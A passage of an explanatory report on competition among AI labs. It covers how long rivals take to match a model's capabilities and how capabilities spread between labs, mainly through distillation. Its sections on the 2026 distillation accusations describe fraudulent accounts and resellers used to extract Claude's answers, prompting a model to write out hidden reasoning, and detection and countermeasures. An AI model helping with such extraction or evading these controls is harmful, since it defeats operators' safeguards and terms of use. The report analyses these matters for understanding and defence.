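Both forms of protection would weaken if changing supplier became less laborious, and agents are good at much of the work involved. If the office manager's company moved from one lab's agent to another's, the new agent could follow the old one's instructions, reproduce last quarter's report, compare it with the original and correct the differences. Many connections to other programs would carry over anyway, because they use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools and data.

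An agent could also help a company leave an established software firm by copying out the records, rebuilding the reports and writing the links to other systems. But the software firm may be harder to leave than the lab, because it often holds years of the customer's data in its own format and can restrict how outsiders extract it. A lab usually holds little more than chat histories and settings, and the customer owns the files the agent works on.

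When a hospital switches suppliers, an agent can fill in the security questionnaire, but a person still has to accept the risk and sign the contract. Switching should therefore become easy first for small firms and developers, who need few approvals, and later for hospitals and banks, if they simplify their procedures.

Cheaper integration would also make the 1990s a less reassuring precedent for the labs. Software sellers survived then partly by charging for integration, support and consulting, and agents can now do some of that work. A lab that turns to those services may have to compete with its rivals' agents. Data centres, access to customers and a willingness to accept legal liability are harder to copy, and Amazon and Google have more of all three than any independent lab.

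## How long rivals take to match a capability

Whether a lab's lead lasts depends on how soon a rival can offer something as good. Estimates from 2026 range from about three weeks to ten months, mostly because people measured different things.

A capability lag is the number of days between the date the first model reached a chosen level of capability, such as a score on a test, and the date a rival's model did. The calculation is simple, but choosing the level and the dates is hard.

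### From GPT-5 to Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0. Google passed that with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, 103 days later. Anthropic passed it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after 182 days. The first model above 150 that Epoch lists as open-weight was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April and scored 151.4. That was 256 days after GPT-5, or about eight and a half months. (GLM-5.1, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, had scored 150.7 two weeks earlier, but Epoch's table doesn't classify it as open or closed.)

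The eight-and-a-half-month gap with GPT-5 overstates how far behind Moonshot was on 20 April, because Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5. A fairer measure is the time since a closed model first beat Kimi K2.6's own score. Gemini 3 Pro had done so 153 days earlier, with a score of 153.4, which puts Moonshot five months behind.

Users of open models waited 256 days for GPT-5's level of performance, and that figure is final. The 153-day figure describes the position of open models on one date, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Neither figure is a forecast of when an open-weight model will match the current leader. On 20 April, no open-weight model had yet matched the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 6.5 points above Kimi K2.6.

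Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.6 in November 2025, which is 0.4 points below GPT-5 and well within the margin of error. If that score counts as a match, Anthropic's lag behind GPT-5 falls from 182 days to 109.

### Epoch's averages for open-weight models

Epoch's index uses more than 50 benchmarks. A simple average of the scores wouldn't work, because hardly any model has taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. It picks the values that bring this formula closest to the scores that models actually got:

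expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one ten points above, 88%. Epoch can compare two models that have never taken the same test by using other models that have taken both of their tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new results.

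In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when closed and open-weight models had reached the same scores since January 2023. Open-weight models were an average of 3.5 months behind (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch reports as three months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average. The average difference in score was 8 points (interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

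The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the interval around the older figure includes four months and the two figures were calculated differently.

Epoch also counts ties generously. It randomly resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates every score, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. The popular four-month figure is therefore better understood as the time until an open model *might* be as good. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure, since Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes 8 points equal to almost seven months of progress.

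Other indices give shorter lags. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the pseudonymous yaroslavvb (2026) measured the lag for each record-breaking open-weight model using the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag fell from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through the same index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take this very seriously. Across 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm, the average lag had stayed just under five months, and much of the apparent catching-up came from coding.

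On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Those gaps date back to 1 September and 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. So the best open-weight model was about three months behind on the day the trend line projected it would draw level.

### Why private tests give longer lags

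People who train models can read the questions in a public benchmark, while the owners of a private benchmark keep theirs secret. In an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The analysis set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. This produced about 110 usable intervals. The analysis dated each interval by the open model's release, because the length of a gap is unknown until it closes. By this measure, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

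The public figure is close to Epoch's after adjusting for how Epoch treats ties. The disagreement is over the private tests. Developers of open-weight models may be leaving test questions in their training data, or training on tasks made to resemble the tests. Epoch has seen the same pattern and warns that its average probably understates the true gap.

Private tests could also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early. The two groups of tests also cover different skills, and all three reasoning benchmarks are private.

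The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. CAISI also checked that it could reproduce some of the developer's scores. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. There, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

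PortBench may just be harder, which would make differences between models easier to see. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than GPT-5.5. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. For work unlike the public tests, a customer should probably expect a lag closer to the private figure.

### GLM-5.2 on different tests

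Several groups tested GLM-5.2 because it was probably the best open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. Comparing their results for this one model shows how much the estimated time to match a capability depends on the test.

CAISI judged the Chinese model's overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. It judged the model's hacking ability to be level with that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These are the most direct official figures on the gap between the United States and China, but they cover only one Chinese model, and Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3 a month later.

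For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short and long hacking tasks. Each short task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, while the long tasks are attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long ones.

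| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's description of its coding ability | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK government, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US government, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US government, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK government, long hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
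| Epoch Capabilities Index, ties not counted | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

The shortest lag in the table is the developer's own figure. Even among the independent tests, the longest lag is twice the shortest for the same model on the same date, so a single number for the gap means little without the name of the test.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gets extra attention in hacking because it shows how long defenders have before anyone can download an ability that labs have so far kept under control. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, so open models seemed to be catching up fast. But AISI warned that they might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking version of Epoch's index and found that the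 best open-weight model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but there is no sign that it kept shrinking.

The lag is also about seven months on a quite different skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best scores on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

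### How quickly closed labs match one another

A frontier lab's closest competitor is usually another frontier lab. Epoch doesn't publish an average lag between closed labs, but its scores and release dates up to June 2026 allow an estimate. The table below shows how many days the other two leading labs took to pass the scores of four models that each set a new high.

| Model that set the level | Release date | First of the other two to pass it | Last to pass it |
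|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Google, 103 days | Anthropic, 182 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, 23 days | Anthropic, 79 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, 56 days | Google, 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Anthropic, 84 days | – |

The first rival took 67 days on average to catch up. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, did not reach the level of GPT-5.4 Pro. There are only four cases, and some scores differ by less than one point, while the margins of error are several points wide. If near misses counted as matches, most of the lags would be shorter. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 0.3 points lower (161.0 against 161.3).

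Even so, two months is much less than the lag of open-weight models. On 16 June, GLM-5.2 still scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was 210 days old. A two-month lag also fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading American labs are within two months of each other. But Meta, also a large American company, didn't pass Gemini 3 Pro's score until April 2026, 141 days after that model's release.

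Epoch AI has also measured how long each model stays at the top of the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 leading models since then have lasted a median of about seven weeks, and none has reached 100 days. A lab's lead can last longer than a single model's because labs often replace their own top model. GPT-5's time at the top ended after 61 days because OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. Four OpenAI models in a row held the top position from o3 in April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro that November, so OpenAI led for seven months even though none of them led for much more than two months.

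A lab that wants to stay ahead has to keep releasing better models. Customers may not notice the difference if each new model replaces the old one in the same product, but rivals will, because each release raises the level they have to match.

### Why gaps reopen

The gap between a leading lab and its rivals widens and narrows in a cycle, which long-run averages hide. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras. Each began when a frontier lab made a new method work and moved well ahead. Other labs then figured out what it had done, partly by distillation, and closed the gap.

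1. **Early scaling, from 2022.** Labs improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 40 on a combined set of the tests of the time, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, with a score of 86.
2. **Reasoning, from September 2024.** OpenAI's o1-preview worked through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12 points of it in January 2025, and an updated R1 matched it in May, after 8.5 months.
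3. **Agents, from late 2025.** Claude Opus 4.5 was reliable enough to do long tasks with tools. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves in each era. Three eras are very few for a trend, and the last halving depends on which model they count from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own agent tests, and open models took six months to match it. Counting from GPT-5.2, the time to catch up fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of about 30% rather than half.

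The earlier cases also show how much the measured lag depends on the starting date. Llama 3.1 came out 16 months after GPT-4, but Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which was only a month old. Open models had caught up almost completely, but seven weeks later o1-preview and its smaller version, o1-mini, reopened the gap. R1 appeared one month after the full o1 and four months after o1-preview, but on Cloutier and colleagues' tests DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match even o1-preview.

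The time to match a capability is measured up to the point when an open model matches the *first* model of each era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The average time between frontier labs' releases has fallen from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the agent era.

The measured gap can therefore change greatly within a day. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was 5 points below the leader on Epoch's index, down from an average of 8 earlier in the year. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, almost certainly too late for Mozilla to include it.

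If Cloutier and colleagues are right about the cycle, how long a lead lasts depends on the kind of advance that produced it. Rivals may match an improvement to a well-known method within weeks. A lab that finds a new method can expect a longer lead, though probably a shorter one than OpenAI had with GPT-4.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these lags are counted from a public release, but labs have their models earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

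Restricted releases make the date even less certain. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which most companies could not use. The model scored 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so its averages leave the model out. Estimates based only on public models therefore understated the lag in the spring of 2026, at least for hacking.

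Chinese labs also have models before they publish them, which shortens the real lag again. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lag is two weeks longer if it is measured to the release of the weights rather than to the announcement, which is a small difference when the lag is seven months but a large one when it is 23 days.

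Public release dates are the right ones for measuring how soon customers can get a matching capability from a rival. The argument that AI speeds up AI research depends instead on when a lab's own researchers start using the model, which outsiders rarely know.

### What scores leave out

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models, thinks Chinese labs pay slightly more attention to benchmarks than the leading American labs do because they want to be seen as close behind. Lambert still considers the Chinese models strong. In use, however, open-weight models have weaknesses. For example, they handle very long inputs less well, so users have to restart agents more often than with Claude or Codex. Google's Gemini 3, a closed model, also had excellent scores, but few people used it for agents.

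Lambert expects open models to struggle more as frontier labs move into accounting, law and healthcare. These fields have few good tests, and less of the training material is public than in programming. A lag in these fields could grow for some time before anyone measured it.

Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily work in their own office, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined agent tests. They attribute this to both Anthropic's software around the model and the limits of benchmarks.

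Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. Suppose a job has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 72% of such jobs, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes only 52%. On a test of single steps, the two agents would differ by only one percentage point.

AISI's main simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on this attack it kept pace only up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. A real agent can often notice and repair its mistakes, so the multiplication above is too pessimistic. AISI calls the evidence from long tasks weaker because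 it has fewer long tests and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan.

### When four months covers more ground

Months are a poor measure of how far a rival trails if the speed of progress changes. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before, so a rival that stayed four months behind would now trail by almost twice as many points as in the earlier period.

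Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For a customer, this could mean that if the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open one can manage just under seven hours.

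If closed models start to improve twice as fast and the lag stays at 4.4 months, the ratio becomes 2^(4.4/2.75), or about three, and the open model can handle only four-hour tasks when the closed one can handle twelve-hour tasks. A company with six-hour tasks could have used the cheaper open model before, but would now need the closed one.

Mozilla also estimates that open models have been improving faster than closed ones on these tasks, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. Dborin's straight-line projection in June also showed the gap closing, but it was off by three months.

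## How capabilities pass from one lab to another

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how rivals catch up. They can notice that something works, read papers, hire people, steal files, copy a model's answers or arrive at the same idea alone. Most advances probably spread in several of these ways at once, so observers can rarely tell how much each contributed.

### Ideas, staff and stolen files

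The easiest thing for other labs to learn from a release is that a method works. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and didn't explain the training. But other labs now knew that reasoning at length worked, and could spend heavily on it with less risk of wasting money. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Rivals had some earlier clues, though. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and had hired Noam Brown, who had built game-playing AI at Meta. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more computation while they answer.

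A lab can learn the method itself from another lab's paper. DeepSeek's paper on R1 also described another model, which learned to reason purely by trial and error, without starting from examples of reasoning. Microsoft has since trained a model the same way, according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra. Moonshot published a change in model design, which any competitor can try, before using it in Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own experiments, the change gave the same performance with 20% less training compute. The leading American labs publish much less about their best models, so papers may now spread more methods from China to the United States than in the other direction.

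Staff who change labs can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Brown moved from Meta to OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell which methods moved with them. Chinese labs seem to gain less this way. O'Brien (2026) reported that Moonshot's founder earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh, but that was at a university rather than a rival lab. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. It also notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay.

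Stolen weights would give a rival a complete working model at once, but not the ability to make the next one. The closest public case is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, when someone posted weights that Meta had given only to approved researchers. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The trade secrets described Google's AI computing systems. Neither case involved one frontier lab taking another's best current model.

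Independent discovery is the hardest to document, because every lab watches the others. Labs with similar chips and data run into the same problems and often try the same solutions, as may have happened with research on reasoning before o1. Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute can compensate by finding new methods faster, noting that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Independent discovery therefore probably explains more of the two-month lag between American labs than of the longer lag of Chinese labs.

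### How a model learns from another's answers

Distillation in its original form, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, trains a student model to match the probabilities that a strong model, the teacher, gives to every possible next word. For example, after writing "Sales in the north" in a summary of a sales report, the teacher might give "rose" a 70% chance of coming next, "grew" 25%, and all other words a combined 5%.

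A paying customer sees only the words that the teacher model picked. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that labs therefore train the student model on the teacher's text. The training program gives the student the prompt and the answer so far, then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next word more likely. Over many answers, the student picks up the teacher's habits, such as how it splits up a problem or checks a sum. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. For an agent, the text is the whole record of a task, including requests to use tools, results and corrections.

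Distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

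After training a student model to copy a teacher model's answers, labs usually use reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks that a program can check and training strengthens whatever led to success. At this stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, which the teacher's answers can't replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, so a lab that copies still needs a lot of chips.

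Good examples make this stage more efficient. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, and the lab gives it 64 tries at each problem. It will succeed at least once on only about 6% of the problems, and it will learn nothing from the rest. If copying good examples raises its success rate to 5%, it will succeed at least once on about 96% of the problems.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* plays down this benefit, because a student can get started without a teacher, and it is harder to build varied practice tasks and checks that the student can't cheat. But a teacher can help with this too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers.

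### The accusations of 2026

American companies have complained about distillation since at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

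Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the traffic partly through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

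Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. For the other two Chinese labs, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, so the two labs collected enough to make a real difference. It is less clear whether the data did make a difference, because training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

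In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. That is more exchanges than Anthropic had attributed to the other three labs combined.

In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, Axios reported. On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

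Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems are reasons not to treat every line of the advisory as established, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

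The most disputed claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, made it in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), and the advisory repeated it. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia of Moonshot joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restrictions on it to 12 June. So Moonshot had a few more days than Xia counted, and K3 came out over five weeks after Fable 5 first went on sale.

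That is still very little time to collect answers, train on them and then run reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to the lack of published evidence. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using the kind of data Anthropic described in February. K3 seems more likely to have been trained on data from older Claude models than on data from Fable.

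China's government rejected the advisory the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce argued that the accusations have no factual or legal basis, that distillation is common practice, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. It threatened countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese companies.

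The ministry is right that Americans also train models on the answers of other labs' models. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. That was legal because Moonshot publishes its weights and lets others learn from them. The American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry doesn't address with its comparison.

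American companies also disagree with each other about distillation. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter in July, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, and Meta releases open weights, so both have less to lose from distillation than Anthropic does.

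### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

AsiaOne describes a practice that has spread from universities into industry, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data. But the documents that Reuters reviewed can't settle the argument, because they don't show how much worse the companies' models would be without the practice. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and neither side has offered such a comparison.

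Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Distillation probably still helps a lot when a lab moves into a field where it has little data of its own. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect problems, get a frontier model's answers and use them as a first training set.

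On this evidence, distillation saves Chinese labs time and money, perhaps a lot of both in new fields. Nothing published so far shows that it is the *main* reason for their progress.

### Why copied answers may fail on long tasks

A student that only copies may do badly as an agent. It learns from situations that the teacher got into, but its own mistakes may put it in situations that the teacher never met. Suppose the student overwrites one of the office manager's regional spreadsheets. If the teacher never did that, no training record includes restoring the file, and the student may go on to make a chart from the wrong numbers.

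Taboga puts this into a formula. If the student departs from the teacher's path with probability *e* at each step, it stays on the path for all *T* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*. The chance of at least one departure is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*

With *e* = 0.01, the chance that a task contains at least one departure is about 10% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 steps, and 95% for 300 steps.

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of a departure, whatever happened before. Real mistakes cluster in tasks that the student finds hard. If half of all 100-step tasks were so familiar that the student never departed, and the other half had a 2% chance of a departure at each step, the average would still be 1% per step, but only 43% of the tasks would contain a departure.

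A departure isn't always a failure, either, because the student may have found another good route or may notice its mistake and fix it. If it recovered from nine departures in ten, only about 10% of 100-step tasks would contain one that it didn't recover from. Taboga's claim that imitation doesn't teach this kind of recovery seems too strong. The agent that made the sales report wrote a program that failed on a blank row, and then corrected it. A student trained on that record would see a recovery, though only from the kind of mistake the teacher makes.

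The formula's bigger weakness is that it covers only copying, while serious labs also use reinforcement learning, which puts the student model in the situations its own mistakes lead to and rewards it for getting out of them. The formula is therefore a good reason to doubt that a lab with few chips of its own can build a strong agent by copying, but it has little bearing on a lab like Moonshot, which can do both stages.

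GLM-5.2 stalled on the long British hacking test. This is consistent with Z.ai having trained it by copying another model, but a model trained without copying could stall in the same way, so the result doesn't show how Z.ai trained it.

### Attempts to stop copying

Labs can make their answers less useful to copy by hiding or summarising the reasoning that leads to them, and they increasingly do so. That reasoning is often the most valuable part for a student model. Google showed users Gemini's reasoning but quickly stopped, and Lambert thinks this was probably to make copying harder. Distillers have looked for ways round such limits. Anthropic says DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them.

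Labs also look for suspicious accounts, such as hundreds that together send tens of thousands of near-identical requests for data analysis, each of which looks harmless on its own. Anthropic has built software to detect such patterns, tightened its checks on accounts for schools, start-ups and security researchers, and begun to share technical clues with other labs and cloud companies. The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers get. This could spoil their training data, but honest customers suspected by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers.

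None of this seems to have stopped distillation. Anthropic described its defences in February, and the alleged Alibaba campaign began two months later and was larger than the earlier ones combined, though better detection may explain part of the increase. When a lab closes one account, the resellers open another. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plans will frighten Chinese labs. Lambert expects limits on chip sales to work much better than limits on access to models, because smuggling chips is harder than secretly collecting a model's answers.

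The courts may not help much against distillation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies lobbied the government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines the practice.

### What each form of release exposes

The more freely people can use a model, the more a rival can collect from it.

| Form of release | What a rival can get | What it still lacks |
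|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Hints from papers, hiring and staff who leave | Answers and weights |
| Restricted release | Proof that the capability exists, and answers if a selected user passes them on | Answers in bulk, and weights |
| Consumer product | Finished answers, limited by what each subscription allows | Full reasoning, and often which model produced the answer |
| Paid access through an API | Answers in bulk to prompts of its choice | Full reasoning, most of the teacher's percentages, and weights |
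| Open weights | Unlimited answers, the full percentages for every word, and the weights | Usually the training data and much of the method |

A lab could make copying harder by offering its best model only inside its own products and not through an API. Competitors could still copy the model through those products. The US agencies accuse Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Lambert expects no leading lab to give up its API soon, because too many customers depend on it.

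If a model's weights are open, a rival can distil it in the original 2015 sense, training a student model to match the teacher's output probabilities, on its own computers and without anyone watching. The rival can also use the teacher to score each word of the student's own attempts, which avoids much of the problem with long tasks.

### Whether withholding a model would slow rivals

If a lab finishes a strong agent but keeps it off the market for three months, a rival that needs the agent's answers has to start three months later. The wait doesn't delay a rival that only needs to know such an agent is possible, as long as the lab announces the agent when it is finished. A rival already working on the same idea may not need the announcement.

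Most of the leading American labs' progress probably doesn't depend on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These labs have similar amounts of compute and hire from the same pool of people, so withholding a product would slow them less than it would slow a lab that relies on distillation. Interconnected, a blog that discusses why some Chinese labs distil, predicts only a temporary setback even for those labs. According to the blog, the independent ones would suffer most, while companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* notes that China also has enough experts to write training examples by hand, as people already do for American labs, though this costs more. Kratsios is more optimistic about cutting off access, and has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as labs get better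 at detecting distillation.

Withholding only the best model may achieve little, since older ones remain on sale. Although access to Mythos Preview was restricted, Anthropic warned in June that Alibaba's use of Claude could help China reach Mythos-level capabilities sooner. Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best one for training others, and that researchers sometimes get better results from a smaller one. To stop rivals from training on its models' answers, a lab would therefore have to withhold much of what it sells, and its competitors would have to do the same.

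## How long a model keeps its customers

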